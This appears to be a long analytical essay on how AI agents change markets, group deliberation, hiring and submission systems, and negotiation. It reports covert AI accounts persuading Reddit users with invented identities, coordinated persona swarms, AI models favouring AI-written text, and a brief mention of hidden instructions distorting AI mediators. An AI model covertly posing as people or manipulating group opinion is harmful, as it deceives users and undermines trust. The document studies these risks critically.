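The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* used a different test and also found that AI systems roughly matched the best human forecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems were compared with human forecasts from 2024. The Metaculus comparison avoids this problem because both teams forecast at the same time.

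None of these contests involved trading, so nobody lost money to a better forecaster. They are relevant to markets because ordinary Polymarket users are not professional forecasters and don't have a week to spend on each question. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from top human forecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the AI company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A trader with such a system can check thousands of contracts for wrong prices.

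AI-assisted trading has shown early signs of profit. FutureSearch's own bets on Kalshi, another prediction market, had gained 6% since June, and one developer at the forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The developer's gain is one of the best results in Kalshi's history, so it is weak evidence of what most AI-assisted traders earn. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a co-founder of Preseen predicts that AI forecasting systems will soon dominate these markets and leave ordinary investors little chance of profit. He sells such systems, but the trend in the Metaculus results makes his prediction plausible.

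### Do people gain more than they lose?

People also benefit from having programs in the market. Aquilina and colleagues accept that the move from human to electronic trading has, on the whole, clearly reduced trading costs, although most of the fall seems to have come by the mid-2000s. Today's investor is better off than one who used a human dealer in 1990, but she pays about 50p more on a £10,000 trade than she would in a market with the same technology and no speed races. The second comparison is the one that matters for deciding whether to change the rules.

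How much a person gains also depends on how she trades. Someone who puts £10,000 into shares and keeps them for 20 years pays a small spread once. She also gets a price that reflects what better-informed traders know, without doing any research. Someone who trades on the news every day is in a much worse position. She trades just after announcements, when fast traders have already taken the good offers and careful ones have withdrawn theirs, so she misses any narrow spread available at quieter times.

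The argument is weaker for people who bet on prediction markets. Leaving aside fees and rewards, one trader's profit there is another's loss, so better prices can't make every trader richer. They mostly benefit people who don't trade and can read the forecasts for free. Galanis cites a study by Bossaerts and colleagues in which a small minority of informed traders earned the profits that good information should bring, and forecasts were better in markets that included such traders. The traders who improve the forecasts therefore also profit at other traders' expense.

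Galanis also cites Weller (2018), who found that algorithmic trading can make prices less informative about companies' real prospects by reducing the amount of new information that traders gather. One possible explanation is that programs detect an investor's buying and raise the price before she has finished, so her research earns her less. Long-term investors who rely on prices to reflect that research would then be worse off too, even if they never trade against a program.

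## Group discussion and decisions with AI participants

People also make decisions by talking, whether in a residents' association, a project team or an online forum. A member can lose influence over the outcome even if nobody interrupts her or deletes her messages. AI participants answer in seconds, write at length and never tire. One operator can also run many of them under different names, and the other members may mistake them for independent people who agree.

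### How a voice loses weight

Suppose ten residents are discussing how much of a £100,000 fund to spend on a playground. Rosa wants to spend £80,000 and the other nine each want to spend £40,000. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) sets out two standard models of how their opinions might change. In the simpler one, the DeGroot model, each person moves to a weighted average of all the opinions in the group. With equal weights, everyone moves to £44,000. Rosa's weight is a tenth, so if she had asked for £10,000 more, the result would have been £1,000 higher.

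Now a developer who wants the money for a car park adds ten AI voices to the residents' online chat, all arguing for £20,000. The average falls to £32,000 and Rosa's weight falls to a twentieth, although nobody has contradicted her. If the number of messages sways the residents, and each AI voice posts three for every one a resident posts, the average falls to £26,000 and her weight to a fortieth. She would struggle to post as often as the AI voices, and better arguments might not help, since AI out-persuaded even expert humans in the typed conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied.

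If the AI voices never change their position and the discussion goes on, the residents end up at £20,000. Ten AI voices halve the distance to that figure in every round, from £32,000 to £26,000 to £23,000. A single AI voice would eventually bring them there too, but would need about seven rounds to halve the distance once.

Real people don't drift indefinitely. The second model, named after Friedkin and Johnsen, gives each person an anchor:

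new opinion = (1 − λ) × first opinion + λ × average of the opinions in the group

The table compares the two models, with λ set to one half in the second. Rosa's weight is how far the residents' average moves when her first opinion moves by £1.

| AI voices | No anchor, after one round | Rosa's weight | With anchor, in the end | Rosa's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £44,000 | 10% | £44,000 | 10% |
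| 1 | £41,800 | 9.1% | £42,000 | 9.2% |
| 10 | £32,000 | 5% | £36,000 | 6.7% |
| 90 | £22,400 | 1% | £32,600 | 5.3% |

However many AI voices join, anchored residents stay above £32,000 and Rosa keeps at least 5%.

Copies can also make a group less accurate. Suppose the residents are estimating the playground's cost, and each guess is typically off by £10,000 in a random direction. The errors partly cancel, so the average of ten guesses is typically off by about £3,200. Ten copies of an equally accurate AI all make the same mistake, so adding them raises the typical error to about £5,200. But if the AI's estimate is typically off by only £3,000, adding the copies reduces the group's error to about £2,200. Whether the group becomes less accurate therefore depends on how accurate the AI is, but Rosa's guess counts for less in the average in both cases.

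An AI can shift a group's opinion without joining the group. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models a network whose members let AI rewrite their posts. In the model, this rewriting can change the network's long-run average opinion.

### One person facing several AI agents

Experiments suggest that adding more voices does not always have more effect, although the model predicts that it does. Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had 94 people discuss social issues with one, three or five AI agents, using the same arguments each time. When the agents disagreed with a participant, three of them moved her opinion by about half a point on a six-point scale, while a single agent had no such effect. Five agents did not do significantly better than one, and some people facing five moved further away from the agents' view.

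Only one of the 31 people who talked to a single agent reported feeling pressure to agree, compared with six of the 30 who talked to five. One participant said the agents were like a high-school clique. People didn't find the larger groups more informative, which makes sense if the agents are copies of one another.

Agreement among AI advisers matters more when a question has a right answer. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked people to predict from short profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000, would reoffend within two years, or would want to meet a date again. After answering, each person saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers, each right 70% of the time. The table shows how often people kept a correct answer when most of a three-member panel was wrong.

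| Task | All three advisers wrong | Two wrong, one right |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

A single ally made people roughly two to three times as likely to stick to the right answer. But unanimous panels also corrected more mistakes. In the income task, people who started with a wrong answer switched to the right one 90% of the time when all three advisers gave it, and 46% of the time when two did. Three advisers improved accuracy slightly more than one did in two of the three tasks, and five brought no further gain. Following a unanimous panel is a reasonable habit if nobody has chosen the advisers in order to mislead.

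The timing of agreement can also affect people's confidence. In Lee and Lee's *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 127 people chatted with three agents over four rounds. On factual questions, opinions changed fastest when all three agents opposed the participant from the start, and slowest when only one did. In another version, two agents that had supported the participant changed sides one after the other. People's confidence then rose late in the discussion, as if the growing agreement were new evidence.

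Some of Lee and Lee's participants suspected coordination when the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, and became surer of their original view. This suspicion may also explain why five agents did no better than three in the earlier experiment. An operator could make its agents disagree about minor points so that they seem independent.

### AI members in human groups

People are bad at telling which members of a group are AI. Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, put 905 people into three-person teams for ten-minute text discussions without telling them that some teammates were AI. Participants correctly identified 30.8% of the AI teammates but also mistook 27.6% of the humans for AI, so they did little better than guessing.

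Some of the AI teammates were supportive and others were contrarian. In teams with two people, a contrarian AI made members feel less safe speaking up and lowered the quality of the discussion, while a supportive one raised the quality. But in a task with an expert solution, ranking equipment for survival in the cold, people who had argued with one contrarian AI improved their own answers more than people in all-human teams did.

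In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the share of AI members in groups of 24. Each group played 40 rounds of a game in which random pairs described the same abstract shape and then saw each other's descriptions. Consensus strength is the average similarity of the final descriptions.

| AI share of the group | Consensus strength |
|---|---|
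| None | 0.695 |
| 12.5% | 8% higher |
| 33.3% | 23% lower |
| 50% | 15% lower |
| 75% | 0.725 |

When three of the 24 group members were AI agents, the agents mostly adapted to the people and helped them agree. When agents made up a third or more of the group, people moved towards the agents' language more than the agents moved towards theirs. In the one-third group, agents contributed 60.7% of the wording the group settled on, after correcting for their smaller numbers.

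When AI agents made up 75% of the group, the group agreed strongly, but on the agents' wording. Human-led groups used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while agent-led groups used words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical". As the AI share rose, people reported agreeing less with the final description.

The agents had no instructions to win. They started with similar wording because they ran on the same model, and they changed it less than the people did. When Chen and colleagues told the agents to hold to their own wording more firmly, consensus weakened, but the agents had more influence on its meaning. The study seems to have run only one group for most proportions of agents to people, so the exact thresholds are uncertain. Nobody had anything at stake in how to describe a shape, either.

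AI members can also help people to be heard. In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) ran a four-day online discussion with 221 students. In threads without AI, 63% of participants received no reply, compared with 27% in threads with ordinary AI participants and 21% in threads with AI participants that had individual personas. Some of that improvement presumably came from the AI's own replies, which students may value less. But the students' own contributions also covered a wider range of ideas, and their average similarity fell from 0.40 to about 0.30.

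The range widened even though AI discussions are narrow when no people take part. In the same researchers' simulations, AI comments had an average similarity of 0.46 to 0.54, compared with 0.225 for real Reddit comments. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), a bot added missing arguments two, five and eight minutes into a ten-minute discussion, which broadened the debate even when participants knew the bot was AI.

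### The covert test on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI's quiet power to persuade* (Gülen, 2025) gives the forum's membership as nearly four million. The accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder, and did not disclose that AI had written them.

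Members of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. Vice's *AI Chatbots Secretly Ran a Mind-Control Experiment on Reddit* reports that a draft of the study found the AI comments three to six times as persuasive as human ones by this measure. iAfrica reports that, according to the draft, users never raised concerns that AI might be writing the comments.

The persuasion figure is tentative because it comes from a preliminary write-up of a study that the researchers decided not to publish. Awarding a delta takes almost no effort and doesn't show that the change of mind lasted. The accounts also invented life stories, which may explain part of their success. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter among the personas. The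 finding that nobody objected is more relevant to group discussion, because it suggests that an operator could add AI members to a real forum without its users noticing.

The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended, and told users on 26 April 2025. They objected that the researchers had manipulated people without their consent, used false identities and broken a rule against AI-written comments. According to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), which analyses 1,532 of the comments, the complaints also covered demographic profiling of users. iAfrica reports that the researchers falsely told the AI models that users had given informed consent.

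Sara Gilbert, who directs a Cornell University lab that studies online communities, argued that the forum itself had suffered because members could no longer trust that they were talking to people. That harm would remain even if every AI comment had been true and helpful.

The researchers replied that they had checked every comment for harm and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. They said that disclosing that AI wrote the comments would have made the study unfeasible. The university at first defended the project's value and called its risks minimal, though it gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) then reported that the researchers had not followed the ethics committee's nonbinding recommendations. Reddit banned the accounts and, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal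 Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, took legal steps against the team.

### Coordinated personas in public debate

A political campaign or a government could run many such accounts together. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) warns of groups of AI agents that imitate human social behaviour and adapt. A person reading a debate might then mistake one operator's opinion for that of a whole community.

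Much of this is still a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues separate documented trends from projections and point out that growing public scepticism could limit the damage. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, calls swarms "a plausible near-future escalation" and says researchers still need observable signs of coordination, persistence and adaptation. It predicts that the kind of damage will vary by place. In Mali, where citizen journalists, the diaspora and foreign campaigns already compete for attention, swarms could deepen existing divisions. They may also be dangerous where a well-organised political actor can direct them.

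The experiments support parts of the warning. People often can't identify AI members, and several agreeing voices can move someone more than one voice with the same arguments. But these studies lasted minutes or days and mostly concerned questions on which people had little at stake. They don't show that a swarm could change an election result. (Floods of AI-written submissions to public bodies are a separate problem, which the next section covers.)

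### AI as a mediator

An AI can also help a group agree without arguing for any side. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Suppose five people disagree about lowering the voting age to 16.

1. Each person writes a short opinion.
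2. One language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based on that person's opinion.
4. A ranked-choice voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks the best drafts.
5. The participants vote on these and criticise the winner, and the system repeats the process with their criticisms.

The simulated election contributed most to producing statements that people endorsed. It also deals with part of Rosa's problem, because each person counts as one voter however much she writes. It would not protect her from ten fake residents, since each of them would count as a voter too.

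The 2024 experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. The lead was modest, but the AI took seconds rather than the minutes people needed. Groups were also less divided afterwards. The first statements weighted minority and majority views in proportion to their numbers, and the revised ones gave minority views somewhat more than a proportional share.

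Later work has mostly raised doubts about using such a system outside an experiment. Tessler and colleagues accept that it might misread people who write in non-standard English, which would reduce their influence unnoticed. The 2024 groups had at most five members, and a statement that must satisfy thousands could be too bland to be useful. Tessler's team suggests dividing 1,000 people into 100 virtual tables of ten, then merging the tables' statements in stages so that participants can check each step, but this still needs testing.

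A dishonest participant can also attack an AI mediator. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) found that hidden instructions in submissions can distort AI-written consensus statements. People may also not want to take part. In a survey of 1,850 Germans described in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, respondents were less willing to join a discussion if AI facilitated it, although they had not seen what such a system produces.

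Other critics object to the goal of maximising agreement. Volpe, cited in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, argues that a system built for this may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, which is for people to reason freely with one another. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, criticise the use of such tools in citizens' assemblies. Participants in the Habermas Machine's procedure never talk to each other directly. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that this loses some of the trust and empathy of meeting in person, but it also frees people from the wish to please the group.

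### Telling a mediator from a participant

A mediator's instructions can help show whether it has an aim of its own. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an assistant that must not argue for or against a policy, praise or criticise a person's view, or try to make anyone less extreme. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) also tests an AI that comments on how a group is deciding but leaves the choice to the group's members.

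An AI agent's instructions are not enough to show that it is neutral, because Chen and colleagues' agents had no aim in the game and still drew people towards their own language. A better test is to change what the members want and measure how much the outcome changes. If every resident wanted to spend £10,000 more on the playground, a neutral mediator's proposal should rise by £10,000. In the discussion with ten AI participants fixed at £20,000, the average after one round would rise by only £5,000.

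An AI whose only goal is agreement could pass this test and still pressure a minority to give in. So members also need to be able to reject a statement or record their dissent, and a mediator should report disagreement as readily as agreement.

Rosa can't run the test herself, because she sees only one version of the discussion. The operator or an outside auditor with access to the system could rerun it with different opinions. But the operator may be the developer who wants the car park, and Weinberg (2026) argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern deliberation that uses AI.

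## When AI agents crowd people out or prefer one another

A person can lose out to AI agents that never bargain with her or try to persuade her. An agent may hire her competitor because the competitor answered first, or an employer may never get to her application because it received a thousand others that took their senders no effort.

### Agents that choose other agents

Hammond and colleagues warn that AI systems may come to deal with one another more than with people. They list availability, response speed, compatibility, cost and bias as possible reasons. Most of these are good reasons from the point of view of the agent's principal.

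Suppose a client's agent is looking for a caterer for an office lunch. It writes to Maria, who is busy cooking and will answer in three hours, and to a firm whose agent quotes a price within a second. Maria would probably be £10 cheaper, but settling the lunch now is worth £15 to the client, so the agent books the firm. Maria lost the booking because she was slow to answer, since an AI agent answering for her would have won it at the same price.

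The disadvantage can grow. Suppose agents choose between the two caterers in proportion to their number of reviews, but give double weight to the firm because it answers instantly. Suppose also that every booking produces a review. If both start with 10 reviews, Maria gets one booking in three. By the time the firm has 1,000 reviews, she has about 100 and gets roughly one booking in 20. This is preferential attachment, in which new connections go mostly to those who already have many.

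Access can also disappear suddenly. A hotel might take phone bookings while one guest in ten books that way, then close the line when the share falls to one in twenty. Guests who don't use an agent would lose that option overnight, even though other guests had switched to agents gradually.

So far, crowding out is mostly a forecast. Hammond and colleagues mention one small case, in which AI bots meant to improve an online forum ended up talking among themselves and sidelining the human members. There is much more evidence about bias.

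### A preference for AI-written text

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five language models wrote their own descriptions of the same items. Each model then chose between the human and AI versions, seeing every pair in both orders. The instruction for products, given in an earlier version of the study, *AI-AI Bias* (2024), told the model that a client wanted a decision, so it had to recommend one product even if the two were functionally identical.

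The table shows how often people and models chose the item with the AI-written description.

| Item | AI writer | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

Laurito and colleagues count as bias only the amount by which the models' preference for AI text exceeds people's. For products that GPT-4 described, the gap is 53 points. It is much smaller for papers and films, where people also tended to prefer GPT-4's text, perhaps because it was better written. The human figures are rough, since they come from only 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item.

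In *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) objects that the models may be reacting to style, or to a real difference in polish, rather than to who wrote the text. In *Reply to Yu et al* (2025), Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues answer that professionals often write product listings and that researchers put a lot of work into their abstracts. They accept that style may be the cause, but argue that good prose is poor evidence of a good product and that the effect on human sellers is the same either way. The cause does matter to Maria, because if models are reacting to style, she can have an AI rewrite her menu.

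Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data to see whether models favour their own writing over other models'. They chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than their general preferences would predict, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment would probably have detected a difference of 3.4 points. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time. Żatuchin has a commercial interest in the answer because he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but the underlying data are public.

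Laurito and colleagues use the term "gate tax" for the price of the AI help that people need to avoid this disadvantage. A preference shared by all models lowers the tax, because one rewrite works on every model, but doesn't remove it. The models chose GPT-3.5's product descriptions only 55% to 76% of the time, so a seller with the better model had an advantage over one with the cheaper model.

All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. Żatuchin cites a 2026 paper on AI search engines in which Wu and colleagues found that Gemini, GPT and Claude shared 79% to 84% of their preferences about web pages.

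### Résumés

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, looked for a similar bias in recruitment. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools were common, removed the opening summary from each, and had a language model write a new one from the rest of the résumé. They then gave the same model only the two summaries and had it pick the stronger one.

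After adjusting for features such as length, tone and vocabulary, Xu and colleagues found that the larger models favoured their own summaries by 67 to 82 points. A gap of 82 points means choosing the AI summary 91% of the time and the human one 9%. The three models for which the researchers had human ratings favoured their own summaries even when the raters thought the human summary was better. The bias was generally weaker, but still present, when the model had only polished the applicant's own summary.

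These figures don't contradict Żatuchin, because they compare a model's writing with a person's. When the choice was between two models' summaries, the results were mixed. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own, while GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek-V3's over its own. An applicant may therefore not need to guess which model the employer uses.

To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues entered five candidates in a pool twice, once with a human-written summary and once with an AI-written one, and had a model pick four for interview. The versions with AI-written summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting. In a real pool, the candidates' experience would also differ and could matter far more than the summary, so the result applies best to applicants who are otherwise about equal.

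Employers can reduce the bias. Telling the models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the summary cut GPT-4o's bias from 82 points to 61 and Llama 3.3's from 79 to 30. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote brought the bias down to 30 points for GPT-4o and 23 for Llama 3.3. Some of the improvement from voting may come from random choices rather than fairer ones, because the two small models can outvote the large one, and a panel that chose at random would show no bias.

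### When effort stops being scarce

Many shared processes never needed a limit on requests because making a request took work. Suppose each job-seeker has time to write five applications, and each vacancy attracts 100, which is as many as the employer can read. Employers then read every application.

Then nearly everyone starts using AI to send 50 applications each. Each vacancy now attracts about 1,000 applications, and the employer reads a random 100 of them. Employers read an average of five of the 50 applications from a job-seeker with AI, the same number as before, but only 0.5 of the five from someone who still writes them by hand. Employers also lose a sign of interest, since spending an evening on an application used to show that the applicant was interested.

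AI agents would crowd people out of other processes in different ways. If tickets or appointments go to whoever asks first, the fastest program gets them, as in the speed races on stock exchanges. A lottery would remove the advantage of speed, but a program that enters under 50 names would still have 50 chances. An office that handles complaints in order of arrival would take longer to reach a serious one if hundreds of trivial ones drafted by AI had arrived first.

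In the job example, a limit of five applications per person would restore the original result and leave AI users no worse off than before they had AI. Enforcing a limit requires someone who can count each person's applications. An individual employer sees only one from each person and can't tell who has sent 50. Scholarly publishing has central bodies that can count, and two of them introduced limits in 2026.

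### Two papers a month

arXiv is a free online repository where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. Volunteer moderators check submissions. According to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, there used to be a practical limit to how fast one person could produce papers, and moderators restricted the few who went well beyond it. Submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, when they also generated almost 9,000 support requests.

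Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it calls a stopgap. Rejected papers count towards the limit because they also take up moderators' time, and a paper with several authors counts only against the person who uploads it (The Insider, 2026).

In October, arXiv received 42,152 papers, another record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September, compared with average growth of just under 3% a month over the previous two years. One month is too little to judge the author cap by, and nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it.

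A cap can also work while total submissions keep rising. Suppose 30,000 people submit one paper each and 500 people submit ten each, for a total of 35,000. A limit of two cuts the second group's papers from 5,000 to 1,000. If the number of people submitting one paper then grows by 15%, the total rises to 35,500, but the heaviest submitters take up much less of the moderators' time, which addresses the original complaint. The Insider quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a relatively small share of authors send in many poor papers. IT之家's *AI 灌水稿激增* (2026) reports that this had delayed good papers by days or weeks. Whether careful authors now wait less would be a better test of the cap than the total.

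People can also easily blame AI for too much. In *Looks Like it is Happening…*, Woit (2026) at first found that submissions in one branch of theoretical physics had nearly doubled in a year, but when he counted by the date of first submission, the increase for January was 13%. Growth has been much faster in arXiv's artificial intelligence section, where The Insider reports a more than sixfold rise in two years.

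### Five papers and a video

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. For 2027, it expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more if it did nothing. It limited each author to five submissions. The public list shows 1,665 papers, or about 17 for each of the committee's 99 members.

Submissions doubled despite the limit of five papers per author. Two similar conferences, SODA and ITCS, grew by 50% and 66%, while ICLR, a much larger machine-learning conference, went from 20,000 submissions to 60,000. The limit probably affects few authors, and it doesn't reduce submissions from newcomers who submit one paper each.

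STOC's other rules require human effort directly. Authors may use AI to write a paper, but at least one of them must appear in a 20–30 minute video explaining the work. STOC treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. An author who got the proof from a chatbot has to learn it before recording, so the video takes more work than it would for someone who already understands the proof and can record it in an afternoon. A cap, by contrast, limits productive and careless researchers equally.

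### Whom the limits burden

The limits also fall unevenly on honest people. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round arXiv's cap by having different co-authors do the uploading. A researcher who works alone can't do this. The two sets of rules can also collide, because STOC required authors to submit every paper to arXiv before its deadline of 2 November. Someone who finished five papers alone in October could have uploaded two that month and at most two more in November before the deadline, so she could not have entered all five without an exception. (The same requirement may explain part of arXiv's October record.)

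The video is also a burden. Reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, which is hard on nervous speakers and people who speak little English. Anyone who needs an exception has to email the committee's chair and justify it.

More targeted rules avoid some of these drawbacks but are harder to enforce. In May 2026, arXiv announced one-year bans for authors who leave clear signs of unchecked AI text in a paper, such as invented references. ETV Bharat (2026) reports that a moderator must flag the paper, a section chair must confirm the evidence, and the author can appeal. These steps protect innocent authors but take up more of moderators' and chairs' already limited time. Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) quotes doubts about whether the policy can work on a large scale. Lindebaum (2026), in *Journals should cap each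 author’s submissions*, prefers limits on volume because nobody can police a ban on AI.

SocArXiv, a social science repository, took the blunter step of turning away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, partly to reduce its moderators' workload, according to its director (Cohen, 2026). This would have excluded people with a single careful paper on AI along with those submitting many bad ones.

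I think a cap on numbers is easiest to justify where a few people cause most of the congestion and each account belongs to a real person. arXiv requires first-time authors to get an endorsement from an established researcher, which gives it some protection against fake accounts but makes it harder for newcomers without contacts to submit.

Another advantage of caps is that people who need AI can keep using it. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wiles and colleagues in which help from a résumé-writing program improved applicants' writing and led to more hiring. Someone who could do a job well but writes poorly may get an interview she would have missed before, and similar help could let her make a complaint that an office takes seriously. This gain needn't vanish when everyone else has the same tool, because poor writing no longer obscures her ability. The advantage of sending 50 applications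 does vanish. Under arXiv's cap, a researcher with weak English can still have AI polish both of her papers each month. STOC's video is harder for her, since AI can prepare the slides but she has to give the talk herself.

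## Whether an AI agent of one's own protects a person

Maria, the caterer who lost a booking because she was busy cooking, would have won it if an AI agent had answered for her. The same remedy seems to fit many of the losses described so far. A person who is slower than a store's agent, and worse at predicting what it will do, could have her own agent deal with it. How well this protects her depends on how strong her agent is compared with its opponents, whether it acts in her interest, and whether she could tell if it didn't.

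### What an agent can do for its user

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces competition and consumer law in the United Kingdom. Its *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) describes how agents could take over tedious jobs such as comparing tariffs, switching providers and pursuing complaints. Households with little time or confidence tend to do worst at these jobs, so they may have the most to gain. A user's slowness and poor memory also matter much less when an agent checks prices all day.

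Early versions of personal AI agents already exist. *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, a column in The Business Times, reports that Meta's assistant Muse found the columnist a cheaper internet plan. Muse then offered to phone the provider's retention team, the staff who try to keep customers from leaving, and ask for a lower bill, which many people avoid doing even if it means overpaying.

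An agent also doesn't lose free time by negotiating, and it has no wish to please a salesperson. In negotiations simulated for Liu's *Faithful Delegates?* (2026), false deadlines and invented legal limits in the other side's messages had no clear effect on how often agents failed their users. But *Loyal Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 changed its financial advice in response to fake endorsements and urgent language, even though it had information about how much ready cash the user needed.

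The best evidence that an agent can make up for a lack of skill comes from *Choose Your Agent*, in which 243 people played the chip-trading game described earlier. An AI helped them in one of three ways. An advisor suggested trades, a coach commented on the player's own ideas, and a delegate traded for the player. All three used the same model, but only the delegate significantly raised the group's total gain. Players with the advisor or coach often changed or ignored good suggestions and went back to their usual cautious trades.

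Players who traded without help also did better when others used delegates. Their surplus rose by 21.6%, because the delegates proposed trades that were good for both sides. The gain for the people who delegated was less certain. The game also allowed more trades that benefit both sides than haggling over a single price does.

### When the other side has a stronger agent

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents in a market for real goods. The company recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Their agents then advertised and haggled on the office messaging system without consulting them again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one for a snowboard identical to the one the buyer already owned. The employees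 then met to hand over the goods.

Anthropic secretly ran four versions of this market at once, with the same people and belongings, and only one version determined who got what. In two versions, everyone had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. This resembles the earlier idea of replaying an encounter with a more capable player, except that both players here were AI.

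People whose agent was Opus completed about two more deals than people whose agent was Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are substantial, since the average price was about $20. In the most striking case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

Anthropic also reports that items cost $24.18 on average when Opus sold to Haiku, compared with $18.63 when both agents were Opus. Those averages seem to cover different goods, so the estimates for the same item are a better guide. Even those estimates may overstate the effect of bargaining skill, because Opus agents could have picked better opportunities.

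In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to its prices or its chances of a sale. The participants were colleagues, some of whom asked their agents to be nice, so this result may be weak evidence about instructions in a tougher market. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* describes work by Imas and colleagues in which instructions did matter. Different people wrote instructions for the same model, and differences between the people carried over into their agents' results and grew larger. People might therefore be unequally protected even if they all had the same model.

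In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated something closer to ordinary shopping. Buyers' and sellers' agents haggled over real products, from electronics to houses, for up to 30 rounds. The seller's agent had an estimate of the wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had its user's budget. The researchers compared deals between two copies of a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, with deals in which one side used a weaker model.

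| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount from the retail price |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% |

Buyers with weak agents paid 1% to 2% more than buyers with the strong agent, and sellers with weak agents received 7% to 14% less. The researchers calculated these percentages from average payments of over $1 million, so they mostly reflect house sales, but even 2% of a house's price is a lot of money.

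The seller's agent mattered more than the buyer's. Changing the buyer's agent against a GPT-3.5 seller altered the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points, while changing the seller's agent against a GPT-3.5 buyer altered it by up to 14.9 points. All the models tested are now old, and newer ones may bargain differently. If this pattern holds, a shopper can gain only a little by upgrading her agent but could lose much more when the store upgrades its own.

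### Agentic inequality

Sharp and colleagues use the term "agentic inequality" for differences in power and outcomes that arise because some people have no agents, worse agents or fewer of them. To have an agent in this sense, a person must be allowed to use it and able to afford it, and it must work in her language and be simple enough for her to operate. People with few alternatives may depend on their agents most, so a poor agent or an interrupted service would hurt them more.

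Agents compete directly, so one person's better agent can leave another person worse off. Many earlier technologies, such as washing machines, were also unequally distributed, but one household's better machine didn't harm its neighbours. An owner of many agents can also pursue many goals at once, which Sharp and colleagues compare to directing a workforce.

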